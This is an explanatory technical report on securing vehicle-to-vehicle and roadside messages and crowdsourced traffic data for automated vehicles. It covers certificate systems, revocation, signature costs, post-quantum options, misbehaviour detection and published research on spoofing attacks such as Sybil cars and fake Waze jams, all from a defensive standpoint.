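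A group of "electors" can vote to remove a root authority and endorse another, and vehicles accept the change once enough electors have signed it. A group of 2n + 1 electors can still function after losing n members, so a group of five could lose two. *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, includes the same main roles and an accredited auditor.

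If a car signed all its position reports with one certificate, anyone with receivers along the road could follow it. Cars therefore use pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identity, and switch between them, perhaps every five minutes. In an early American trial, each certificate was valid for a single five-minute period, so a car needed 105,120 a year, most of which would have expired while it was parked. Brecht and colleagues recommend giving each car at least 20 reusable certificates that are all valid for the same week. But someone who hacks one car can then pose as 20 cars, which is called a Sybil attack.

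To protect drivers from insiders as well, different organisations have to run the registration authority and the pseudonym certificate authority. The registration authority knows which car made a request, but only the pseudonym certificate authority knows which certificates were issued in response, and it doesn't know the car's identity. A taxi painted in its operator's colours gains little privacy from pseudonym certificates, but it still has to check messages from other cars that use them.

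Brecht and colleagues based their design on a risk assessment that assumed messages between vehicles would only produce warnings for human drivers. The assessment concluded that an attack on the SCMS posed no direct risk to life. An automated vehicle's designer can't simply reuse it, because the assumption is false for an ADS that maintains its speed based on a signed message.

### Removing a compromised unit

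If somebody hacks a car and makes it broadcast false positions, other vehicles report it to a misbehaviour authority, which decides whether to revoke its certificates. If so, the registration authority refuses to give the car new ones. The car may already hold certificates for the next one to three years, so the misbehaviour authority also adds it to a revocation list.

At 20 certificates a week, a car has 3,120 over three years. Listing each by an eight-byte identifier would take about 25 kilobytes per car. The SCMS uses linkage values to reduce this to about 40 bytes. Two separate linkage authorities each assign the car a secret seed. Every week they put the seed through a one-way function to get the next week's seed, and they derive one number per certificate from each weekly seed. The system compares the two authorities' numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where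 they match, and puts the result, the linkage value, in the certificate. For example, 9 and 12 are 1001 and 1100 in binary, which combine to 0101, or 5.

To revoke the car, the misbehaviour authority publishes both of the car's current seeds. Every receiver can then calculate the linkage values of the car's present and future certificates and reject messages that use those certificates. Nobody can run the one-way function backwards, so the car's earlier journeys remain private.

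The design assumes that every vehicle can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes. If the fleet reaches 300 million, 10,000 entries would cover only one car in 30,000, so a security flaw in one popular model could easily overflow the list. Vehicles would then have to keep only the highest-priority entries.

Distributing the list is also difficult. *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes frequent updates as impractical in highly mobile networks. Brecht and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours, with cars passing the list to each other. Distribution should be easier for a robotaxi operator, which can send new lists to its cars over the cellular network. But no method of distribution helps until someone notices that a key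 has been stolen.

### The European credential system

The EU system has a similar structure with different names. According to TÜV NORD's *Testing & Certification of Cooperative Intelligent Transport Systems (C-ITS)*, an enrolment authority authenticates a car or roadside unit, and an authorization authority then issues it certificates, called "authorization tickets", for signing messages. A root authority must pass an audit to join the European trust list. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2019), pseudonyms change frequently for the same reason as in the American design, which is to let receivers check messages with as little effect on privacy as possible.

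European systems have no way to revoke tickets, so the authorities can only refuse to issue new ones. A hacked car or roadside unit can keep signing valid messages until its stored tickets run out. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests shortening this period by requiring vehicles to contact the credential system once or several times a day. The number of weeks of tickets a unit can store therefore matters when judging a European system. An operator could also keep its own blocklist of roadside units it knows are compromised, though this is harder for cars that change pseudonyms.

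### A thousand signatures a second

If 100 neighbours each send ten messages a second, the receiver must verify 1,000 signatures every second. A single processor core checking them one at a time would have one millisecond for each. If it also verified the sender's certificate every time, it would have 2,000 verifications to do and half a millisecond for each.

Small computers are much slower than that. In *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System*, Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026) estimated that verifying one ECDSA message and its certificate takes 9.7 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and 14.1 milliseconds on an Android device. That is about 104 messages a second on the Raspberry Pi and 71 on the Android device. The researchers conclude that the Raspberry Pi can handle dense traffic, which they put at 100 messages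 a second, and that the Android device can't.

That requirement is too low, because it counts only the cars in one lane along 300 metres of road. A radio with a 300-metre range receives messages from both ahead and behind. At the same density of 33 cars per kilometre in each lane, a four-lane road would have 80 cars within range, together sending 800 messages a second.

A receiver could roughly halve the time per message by remembering which certificates it has already verified. Even then, 1,000 messages a second would need about five Raspberry Pi cores, and the computer has four. *CATS* (2025), a framework for cooperation between automated vehicles, reports verification times of less than 10 milliseconds on faster hardware (one laptop processor and two desktop ones). That is fast enough for a single message, but a core that took the full 10 milliseconds could handle only 100 a second.

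One solution is dedicated signature-checking hardware, and another is to verify only the messages that could affect what the vehicle does next. As the taxi approaches the junction, it may need the signal timing and reports from ten cars that could cross its path, a total of about 110 messages a second. But the receiver has to choose these messages before it knows whether they are genuine. An attacker can claim to be nearby to get priority, or flood the receiver with badly signed messages to use up its time. The receiver should reserve some capacity for roadside units and limit the time it spends on senders whose signatures keep failing. Yoshizawa, Abidin and colleagues (2026), in *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication*, warn that an attacker could combine delayed verification with spoofing or blinding the vehicle's sensors. A load test should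 therefore include invalid messages as well as 1,000 valid ones a second, and measure how old each message is when the ADS uses it.

Security fields also take up most of the radio message. According to Abrar and colleagues, the basic content of an American position report is 39 bytes. The security fields bring the total to 139 bytes with a certificate digest or 301 bytes with the full certificate.

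### The cost of quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key. Yoshizawa and colleagues report that NIST, the US standards agency, proposes to disallow ECDSA after 2035. Its earlier date of 2030 applies to a weaker form of ECDSA than V2X normally uses.

The problem is how long the equipment lasts. Abrar and colleagues give a service life of nearly 15 years for vehicles and up to 20 for roadside units, and Chen and colleagues list American root certificates as valid for 70 years. Signal-timing messages recorded today would not help a forger in 2036, because a receiver would reject them as out of date.

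Replacement signature methods exist, but they produce much longer messages. The sizes below follow the calculation in Abrar and colleagues.

| Signature method | Position report with digest | With full certificate | Fits in one American radio transmission (2,481 bytes)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 139 bytes | 301 bytes | Yes |
| Falcon-512 | 741 | 1,735 | Yes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,495 | 3,904 | No |
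| SPHINCS+-128s | 7,931 | 8,060 | No |

ML-DSA-44, which NIST has standardised, exceeds the limit by 14 bytes even with a digest. Falcon-512 fits, but its standard was still unfinished in July 2026.

The calculations are fast enough. Verifying an ML-DSA-44 signature took Yoshizawa and colleagues 1 millisecond on a commercial V2X unit, although their timings appear to be rounded to whole milliseconds. Signing times vary more. Signing with Falcon-512 took 2 milliseconds on their unit but 21 milliseconds in *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* (2026). Falcon relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic, so differences in hardware and software may explain the gap.

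Radio capacity is a bigger obstacle. Abrar and colleagues simulated a junction with traffic lights and required at least 90% of position reports to arrive. With 10 vehicles per kilometre and a clear line of sight, 94.9% of reports signed with ECDSA arrived, and 92.8% of those signed with Falcon. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, the figures were 95.4% and 79.9%. Falcon's rate fell because each Falcon message occupied 40% of the channels available at that moment. When buildings blocked the line of sight, neither method reached 90%. The simulator also allowed a channel allocation for full Falcon certificates that the American radio profile prohibits, so a compliant system might do worse.

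Splitting a message into fragments keeps each one within the size limit but makes losing the message more likely. *Quantum-Seeded Distributed Post-Quantum Group Signatures for 5G V2X Communications* gives the example of a hazard warning signed with ML-DSA-65, a stronger version of ML-DSA-44. The warning is 3,442 bytes long and is sent in three fragments, all of which must arrive. The paper's failure rate of about 3% is consistent with a 1% chance of losing each fragment.

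Chen and colleagues propose that the authorities sign certificates with Falcon while vehicles still sign messages with ECDSA. They report that a message with a full certificate grows from 212 to 813 bytes, one with a digest stays at 122 bytes, and verification becomes faster. They argue that a vehicle's ECDSA key is safe because its certificate lasts a week and a quantum computer would need 177 days to find the key. However, that figure is an estimate for a different method, RSA-2048, and the argument would fail if a machine could find the key in three days. The proposal would still protect the long-lived certificates, which matter most because anyone who could forge the root's signature could approve any device.

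Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest replacing the long signature and key with a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that the sender has a valid signature without transmitting it. The message is then always 1,644 bytes. But on their V2X unit, each proof took at least 80 milliseconds to create and 11 to check, so checking 1,000 messages would take 11 seconds. A more basic problem is that a quantum computer that could forge ECDSA signatures could probably forge the proofs too, because the proof system they used, Bulletproofs, depends on the same kind of mathematical problem as ECDSA.

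Quantum-resistant signatures may be easiest to introduce for signal timing messages, because one roadside unit can serve a whole junction and its longer messages would add little to total radio traffic. Vehicles and roadside units would still need new equipment or software. Abrar and colleagues say that no commercial vehicle or roadside unit supports these signatures in its production software.

### Patchy deployment and unsigned messages

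Deployment is still patchy in the United States, Europe and China. The US government proposed in 2017 to require V2X radios in new cars but withdrew the proposal in 2023, leaving the decision to carmakers and road agencies such as Utah's. In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted the radios to the Golf since 2019. That same year, EU governments blocked a Commission regulation that would have set binding rules for anyone who deployed the technology. The Commission had already noted that Europe had two short-range radio technologies that couldn't communicate with each other. China selected 20 cities and groups of cities for large pilots in 2024. It has its own cryptographic standards, and although the IEEE format has an option for the Chinese hash algorithm, SM3, an American receiver would still reject a Chinese message unless it trusted a Chinese root authority.

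An automated vehicle must be able to drive through a junction without any signed messages. It may also receive unsigned messages, which the IEEE format classes as "unsecured data". The safest general rule is that an unsigned message may make the vehicle more careful but never less. If an unsigned message indicates that the light will stay green for six more seconds, the vehicle should ignore it and rely on its cameras. If the message is about a stopped car around the bend, the vehicle can slow down a little and look for it, since slowing down needs little proof. The operator should limit how often this can happen, because otherwise someone with a cheap transmitter beside a busy road could slow every automated vehicle that passes. UN Regulation No. 155 treats verifying the authenticity and integrity of incoming messages as a defence against spoofing, so a designer who uses unsigned messages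 should be able to show that a forged one can't do serious harm.

If a junction that normally sends signed messages switches to unsigned ones, an attacker may be jamming the real roadside unit and broadcasting a substitute. The taxi should then treat the junction as if it had no radio, and the operator should tell the road agency. The taxi should give a message with an expired certificate no more weight than an unsigned one, since the sender could be using an old stolen key.

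## Checking whether a validly signed message is true

A message with a valid signature can still be false. In *A secure road traffic congestion detection and notification concept*, Ta and Dvir (2020) use the term "insider attackers" for compromised cars and roadside units that sign false messages with their own valid keys. Faults can also cause false messages. In *Commsignia stops AVs behaving badly*, Spencer (2022) gives the example of a lamppost camera with dirty or broken glass.

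Misbehaviour detection means finding messages that are validly signed but false, whether because of an attack or a fault. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022) limits the term to incorrect content, which excludes attacks that only flood the channel. It includes false content in misbehaviour reports, so a car that sends a false report about another car is also misbehaving.

### Checks in order of cost

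The simplest checks need only one message and a little arithmetic. A receiver can reject a car that reports an impossible speed, or a position too far away for its radio signal to have arrived. In *VeReMi*, Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) tested range limits from 100 to 800 metres. Low limits caught more attackers but also rejected many honest cars. They also tested a rule that distrusts any unknown sender that first appears close by, since cars usually approach from a distance. This rule never did better than the other checks, and on real roads it would also wrongly distrust a nearby car whenever that car changed its pseudonym certificate.

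If the receiver remembers earlier messages, it can check whether a car's messages are consistent over time. Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 metres per second, but its last two reported positions, one second apart, are only 8 metres from each other. The speed and the positions can't both be right. But cars that report accurately also produce mismatches. A car that brakes hard from 15 to 9 metres per second in one second covers 12 metres, so its average speed is 3 metres per second higher than the speed in its latest message. The strictest limit that van der Heijden and colleagues tried, 2.5 metres per second, would flag it. Sending ten messages a second shrinks this difference to 0.3 metres per second, but small errors in position then matter more.

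Comparing messages from different senders takes more work because the receiver has to track all the traffic around it. If one car reports standing still in the middle lane and ten others report driving through the same spot, at least one report is wrong. If the receiver believes the majority, a Sybil attacker can use 20 valid certificates to pose as 20 cars and outvote the ten honest ones.

The direction of the radio signal can help expose the fake cars. All 20 transmit from one antenna, so their signals arrive from the same direction even if their reported positions are spread along the road. Signal strength is a weaker clue because an attacker can vary the power. Shen, Wan and colleagues point out in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* that one direction-based scheme needs extra hardware and enough reflecting surfaces nearby.

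The most demanding check compares the message with data from the vehicle's own cameras, radar and map. It is also the best check, because the sender doesn't control those sources. Spencer describes field demonstrations by Commsignia, a maker of V2X equipment, and its partners. In one, the roadside network sent a false message about an object on the road, and the car's radio unit detected that the radar showed nothing there. In another, a message indicated that every direction at a junction had a green light, and the software checked the lights and filtered the message out. Spencer gives no error rates for either demonstration.

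Sensors have a shorter range than radio. Shen and colleagues put the effective range of traffic cameras at about 100 metres and that of V2X radio at more than 300. A vehicle's own sensors may have a longer range than a traffic camera, but they can't detect anything around a bend or behind a lorry. Messages are most useful for those places, so the vehicle often can't use its sensors, the best check on a message, when it most needs them.

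### A false report of a stopped car

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when it receives a signed message from a car that has supposedly stopped in the taxi's lane, 300 metres ahead. The car is actually still moving, and its owner has hacked its radio to clear the lane behind him.

The reported position is within radio range and a speed of zero is plausible, so the message passes the simplest checks. If the same car reported 30 metres per second one second earlier, the taxi can detect the lie, because no ordinary car can brake that hard. A more careful attacker would lower the reported speed over five seconds, and the taxi would not detect the lie.

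Van der Heijden and colleagues included a similar attack, in which a car drives normally and then keeps repeating one position. A check for cars that hardly move detected it easily. But a car that has really broken down doesn't move either, so a taxi that relied on this check would also discard genuine warnings it needs.

Other cars may show whether the message is true by reporting that they have just driven through the spot. If no such reports arrive, the taxi has to wait for its own sensors. Suppose they can confirm from 100 metres away that the lane is empty. Braking comfortably at 3 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 150 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so it can't keep that speed until it sees the spot. From 24 metres per second, it needs only 96 metres. Slowing from 30 to 24 over the 200 metres before the spot comes into view takes a deceleration of about 0.8 metres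 per second squared, which a passenger would barely notice. The taxi can therefore prepare for a stopped car without deciding whether there is one.

False reports are more dangerous when they make a vehicle less careful. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates cars that react to false messages and so change the traffic around them. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The car behind accelerated from near standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 metres per second. A real automated car should brake when its radar detects the obstacle, but the simulated one relied on the message, and the researchers had disabled the simulator's safe-speed check during such reactions. Designers should still treat a signed report that nothing else confirms like an unsigned message, and let it make the vehicle more careful but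 not less.

The full simulation had 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of them attackers, and 150 honest cars that reacted to messages. Falsified speeds raised the number of collisions from 66 to 105. The other eight groups of attacks, which included false headings and replayed data, produced between 60 and 76 collisions. Gaber and colleagues ran each case only once, with the same random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

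They also recorded a knock-on effect that no check on messages could catch. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car behind it began to move. This car broadcast its real movement, and a second honest car moved off in response to that true message.

### One hacked car at a signalled junction

Roadside equipment can also be deceived. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation that times traffic lights using the positions and speeds that cars broadcast. I-SIG had cut total delay by 26.6% in earlier tests. The study assumed that all messages carried valid signatures and that a single attacker could falsify only his own car's position and speed.

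In tests that connected the I-SIG software to a commercial traffic simulator, one car's false data raised total delay by as much as 68.1% on snapshots of traffic at a generic junction. I-SIG normally cuts delay to 73.4% of its level without the system. A 68.1% rise would bring it to 123.4%, so delay would be higher than if the city did not use I-SIG.

The researchers then modelled a real junction, where they had filmed the traffic for an hour and counted the cars by hand. The table shows how much the attack increased total delay, averaged over three one-hour runs. A "stage" is one group of green lights in the signal plan.

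| Cars with V2X radios | Planning two stages ahead (the default) | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

By default, the system plans only two stages ahead because roadside computers were too slow for more, and this gave the last car to arrive far too much influence over the plan. Planning five stages ahead almost solved the problem when every car had a radio. When fewer cars had radios, the system had to estimate the positions of cars without them, and one false report could make it infer a long queue that didn't exist. Real queues then grew in the neglected lanes until cars waiting to turn left blocked the lanes beside them. In one run, 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

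The lower rows of the table matter most. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 25 to 30 years after a federal mandate for 95% of cars to have radios, and the government has since dropped the mandate.

An automated taxi waiting at this junction couldn't detect the attack by checking the messages it receives. The signal timing in them is true, since the light will stay red for that long. The cars' reports have to be checked at the roadside, before the system uses them. Chen and colleagues suggested comparing the reports with data from sensors that an attacker can't easily control, such as the vehicle detectors already buried at many stop lines. They also called for faster roadside computers and for control methods that still work when few cars have radios.

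Keeping the control software secret may not help much. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can't see I-SIG's control logic and instead learns a substitute model of it.

Shen and colleagues developed the idea of comparing reports with roadside sensor data. Their detector checks cars within the sensors' range directly and uses a standard traffic model for those beyond it. In the model, each driver follows the path of the car in front, about 1.0 to 1.7 seconds later and 6 to 10 metres further back. The detector flags a car as suspect if its reported position is far from the model's prediction, then recalculates the signal plan without that car to test whether it was causing the delay.

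In simulation, this detector caught at least 95% of the 2018 attacks, with a false-alarm rate of up to 7%. When every car had a radio, it caught all the attacks with no false alarms. Live use raised the false-alarm rate by up to five percentage points, because the detector can't wait long for cars without radios to come into view. Most of them came into view within about six seconds, and the jams took around 18 minutes to build up, so a road agency would have time to act.

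### Detection scores

A detector's recall is the share of false messages that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged messages that are false. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. If the F1 score is 0.82, recall and precision are both at least 0.69.

Most published scores come from VeReMi, a family of simulated datasets whose labels show which messages are false. The 2018 version has 225 simulated runs in Luxembourg and five ways of falsifying a position. None of the four simple checks that van der Heijden and colleagues tested worked against all five. The range check detected fixed and random positions well. The speed check worked well against a random error around the car's true position, but failed when an attacker shifted every position by the same amount, because the false path was as smooth as the real one. The check for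 cars that hardly move had a precision of 0.3 against that attack in heavy traffic, no better than flagging messages at random, since 30% of the cars were attackers.

Machine learning does better on the same kind of data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) compared a detector trained by reinforcement learning with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. They used the extended VeReMi dataset from 2020 and also removed values at random to imitate lost messages and faulty sensors.

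| False data | Reinforcement learning, F1 | XGBoost, F1 | Reinforcement learning, 20% of values missing | XGBoost, 20% of values missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

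Delayed messages are hard to detect because everything in them was true a moment earlier. The timestamp check for signed messages blocks replays of old messages, but a hacked car can sign old data with a new timestamp.

Sedar and Kalalas then let the attacker fill the gaps in the data with values chosen to look normal. The reinforcement-learning detector, which had scored better against ordinary attacks, missed between 58% and 78% of these attacks, while XGBoost missed between 0.3% and 35%. The reinforcement-learning detector's overall accuracy still stayed around 0.9, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

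That experiment also shows that a detector can miss an unseen attack that differs only modestly from a familiar one. Better evidence on unseen attacks is scarce. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026), in *VeReMi NextGen*, provide a newer dataset based on the German city of Ingolstadt, with 15 attack types, including sudden stops, feigned braking and a fake traffic jam made of Sybil vehicles. They report that its attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. Training and testing use different parts of the city, so the scores measure how well a detector works on unfamiliar roads, but they don't measure how well it detects unfamiliar attacks, because the same 15 types appear in both parts. To test that, a buyer could ask the supplier to leave one type out of the training data and report the recall for that type.

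The new dataset also lacks the signal strengths that the 2018 version had, so researchers can't use it to test whether radio measurements expose a Sybil attack. Messages in which cars share what their sensors detect have had less attention than reports of a car's own position. In 2021, *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* pointed out that the standards under development didn't yet cover these shared detections properly. Yüce (2026) has since released *Synthetic Collective Perception Message Dataset Derived from BurST-ADMA*, which the accompanying paper calls the first synthetic dataset for the purpose.

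### Why most alarms are wrong

False messages are probably much more common in these datasets than on the road. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled copy of the 2020 data, about 41% of the records are false. Suppose that on a real road 1 in 10,000 messages is false, and that a detector catches 99% of false messages and raises a false alarm for 1% of true ones.

If 100 of a million messages are false, the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 true messages, which is 9,999. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct. On the dataset, 98.5% of its alarms would be correct. Accuracy is even more misleading when false messages are this rare, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

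In dense traffic, with 1,000 messages arriving a second, this detector would raise about ten false alarms a second. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the taxi skip one position report, because the same car sends another a tenth of a second later, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm made the taxi distrust a car for the rest of the journey.

An alarm is more reliable when several independent checks agree. Before any check, the odds that a message is false are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 99 times as likely for a false message as for a true one, so it multiplies those odds by 99. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability that the message is false rises from 1% to about 50%. A third alarm raises it to 99%. If the taxi acts only when all three checks raise an alarm, it still catches 97% of false messages, and false alarms fall from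 ten a second to about one every 17 minutes.

Combining checks works only if they are independent. When two checks both rely on the sender's reported position, tall buildings that disturb its satellite reception can set off both. If the second check also gives a false alarm in half the cases where the first does, its alarm raises the probability that the message is false only from 1% to 2%. An attacker can also pass both checks by making the false positions and speeds consistent. Radar and roadside cameras are better to combine with a check on the message's contents, because the sender's faults and lies don't affect them. Twenty Sybil cars that confirm each other's reports count as only one source, because one attacker controls them all.

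Van der Heijden and colleagues looked for checks that would work well together by measuring how evenly each check's errors were spread among the receiving cars. They used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. False alarms from the check for cars that hardly move were spread very unevenly, so a second check might correct it where it fails.

The rate of 1 in 10,000 won't hold everywhere, either. Near a hacked roadside unit, half of all hazard warnings could be false, so vehicles should take an alarm there seriously. A detector should raise its estimate of this rate for a place or sender after several independent alarms.

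### Reporting misbehaviour, and false accusations

A car can protect itself by ignoring a false message, but to protect others it can also report the sender to the misbehaviour authority. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) is the current version of TS 103 759, the European standard for these reports, and SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) is its American counterpart. The two are partly compatible, since ETSI's published code for the report format imports a module for American position reports. But a shared format doesn't ensure that all cars detect the same misbehaviour. ETSI (2023) lists interoperability tests mainly for simple checks on speed, position and acceleration.

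Cars can't report every alarm, because at ten false alarms a second, one taxi would send 36,000 useless reports an hour. If it waited for three independent checks to agree, it would send about four an hour.

An attacker could also use false accusations to get a car's certificate revoked even though its messages were true. The simplest way is to sign one with a hacked car's key, and a Sybil attacker could send 20 that appear to come from different witnesses. The authority can find out that they all came from one car only by linking pseudonyms that the credential system deliberately keeps separate.

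Van der Heijden and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which the attacker tricks an honest car into making the accusation. For example, the attacker could simulate a traffic jam with Sybil cars, so that the one real car reporting a normal speed appears to be sending false data. An honest car could then accuse it in a report that is validly signed but wrong.

An authority can protect itself by asking for evidence it can check. If a car's signed messages put it in two places a kilometre apart within a second, the accuser can forward both messages, which can't have been forged without the car's private key. They prove that the car sent inconsistent data, but not whether the cause was an attack or a fault. If the accuser instead reports that a radar showed an empty lane, the authority has to trust both the accuser and the radar, so it should act only if several unrelated cars agree. Careful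 attackers keep their messages consistent, so the evidence against them will usually be of this weaker kind.

Cars could also warn nearby cars directly about a suspect car, an option discussed in ETSI's *Pre-standardization study on Misbehavior Detection*. The warnings would arrive within seconds, but nobody would have investigated them first, so some could be false. A sensible compromise is for cars that receive a warning to check the suspect car's messages more closely and leave revocation to the authority.

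Roadside units are easier to investigate because they stay in one place. A taxi operator can compare the signal timing a unit broadcasts with what its cars' cameras recorded at the junction on several days. If the two differ, staff can send the recordings to the road agency, which may only need to replace a faulty clock.

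## Checking traffic data that arrives through servers

Signed radio messages usually travel straight from the sender to the vehicle, which can check the signature. A road closure notice that arrives over the internet may pass through several organisations' computers first, usually without a signature from its author. The vehicle can authenticate the last server, but an intruder or a software fault at any earlier server could have changed the notice.

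### From a closed bridge to the taxi's route

In the earlier example, a driverless taxi learned from its operator that a bridge on its route had closed. Suppose a county engineer found a crack in the bridge and entered the closure in the county's road database, with a reopening time of 6 a.m. A data exchange, a server that collects reports from many agencies, copied the entry and converted it to a standard format. A map company combined the closure with drivers' reports and speed data from their phones. The operator downloaded the updated map data and sent the taxi a detour.

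| Where the closure is | Who could falsify it there | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|
| County's road database | Anyone with a staff login | The exchange can check the county's certificate and whether the county is responsible for that bridge |
| Data exchange | Its staff, an intruder or faulty conversion software | The map company can check the exchange's certificate and compare the closure with the county's own feed, if there is one |
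| Map company | Its staff, an intruder or users who send false reports | The operator can check the map company's certificate and look for the closure in other sources |
| Operator's servers | Its staff or an intruder | The taxi can check the operator's certificate and compare the closure with what its sensors detect |

Real chains are similar. Agencies that use mapping software from the company Esri can now send road closures to Google Maps and Waze through a programme called Waze for Cities, according to Mitchell's *Esri Opens Community Maps Road Closure Sharing to Google Maps And Waze*. More than 100 communities already contribute closures. Some chains start with an extra step. Maricopa County, Arizona, collects work-zone data from its regional partners before publishing it, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) Feed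 Data Sample* (2020).

European road authorities and traffic centres exchange data on closures in the DATEX II format, which has fields for the source of a report and the period when it is valid. The American counterpart for roadworks is the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx). Rutgers CAIT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)* explains that many agencies already had data on their work zones, but without a common standard, the data was costly for carmakers and navigation companies to use. Automated vehicles were among the intended users of WZDx from the start.

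A standard format helps a receiver interpret a closure, but it doesn't prove who wrote it. OHGO's *Work Zone Documentation*, which covers Ohio's feed, lists the publisher, data sources, contact person and update frequency as optional fields. Even when the publisher field is filled in, it is only text, so anyone who can change the closure can probably change the publisher's name too.

An operator can confirm that a feed is official by looking it up in the US government's *Work Zone Data Feed Registry*. When an agency moves its feed, the registry adds an entry for the new address and gives the old entry an end date. An operator that receives an email about a new address should check that it is in the registry before changing anything. Some feeds also require an API key, a kind of password for software. The key identifies the operator to the publisher, but it doesn't verify the publisher's identity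 to the operator. To do that, the operator's software has to check the certificate of the publisher's server when it connects.

### Forged traffic on the radio, in Waze and on Google Maps

Before most cars had internet connections, many received traffic reports through RDS-TMC, a data service that FM stations broadcast alongside their music. *Hijacking RDS-TMC Traffic Information signal* (Barisani and Bianco, 2007) describes the format. A basic message contains an 11-bit event code and a 16-bit location code, which the navigation system looks up in stored tables. Every 16 bits of data come with 10 check bits, which help the receiver detect errors caused by radio interference. The check bits don't protect against forgery, because the method for computing them is in the published standard.

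Barisani and Bianco used cheap electronics to send their own messages to a car's navigation system. eWeek reported that these false alerts could include fog, plane crashes and boxing matches. Barisani told eWeek that drivers "implicitly trusted" the traffic information on the display.

Some commercial services encrypted their messages so that only subscribers could use them. The two researchers' slides, *Injecting RDS-TMC Traffic Information Signals* (2007), describe this encryption as irrelevant to their goals, and the researchers worked with unencrypted messages. *A determined hacker decrypts RDS-TMC* (2013) describes breaking the encryption with an ordinary FM radio, a sound card and a computer. Stronger encryption would not have prevented false messages if all subscribers shared a key, because any subscriber could have used that key to encrypt one.

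When traffic data arrives over the internet, a car or phone can authenticate the server that sent it, which solves part of the problem of forged data. But many of those servers now get their traffic data from the public, so a forger can deceive the server instead of the car.

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) describes a test on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' positions. The researchers ran 15 copies of the app on a server and gave them false positions on a university campus in Haifa. Simulated cars that stood still had no effect. Slow ones had an effect only after the researchers had driven them at 70 kilometres an hour, apparently because Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones on the same road. Waze then displayed a traffic jam and recommended a different route. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after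 the simulated cars stopped driving.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, went further by replacing the full app with small scripts, thousands of which could run on one laptop. On empty roads, a single simulated car was enough to create a jam. Where fast and slow cars disagreed, the researchers inferred that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group:

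displayed speed = (n₁ × v₁ + n₂ × a) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of cars in the larger group and v₁ is their speed, n₂ is the number in the smaller group, and a is the plain average speed of all the cars. Suppose three fake cars report 10 miles an hour on a motorway while two real ones report 65. The plain average is 32 and the displayed speed is 18.8, well below the 40 at which Waze showed a jam on such roads. With two fake cars and three real ones, the displayed speed is 56.2 and the map shows no jam. An attacker can therefore control the displayed speed by adding enough fake cars to outnumber the real ones, which costs almost nothing.

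As a defence, Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested comparing a phone's reported position with the location of the mobile-phone mast it is using. Wang and colleagues suggested checking that phones had been near each other. The server would instruct one phone to broadcast a random Wi-Fi network name, and a second phone would report the name it received. In tests at motorway speeds, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Over time, real phones would build up many such encounters, while scripts could have them only with each other and with the attacker's own phones. In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, an attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to make the fake users indistinguishable from real ones.

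Ta and Dvir propose a stricter defence, in which cars sign their congestion reports with keys kept in a hardware security module. An attacker would then need a stolen key to send false reports from a script, but the system could no longer use data from ordinary phones.

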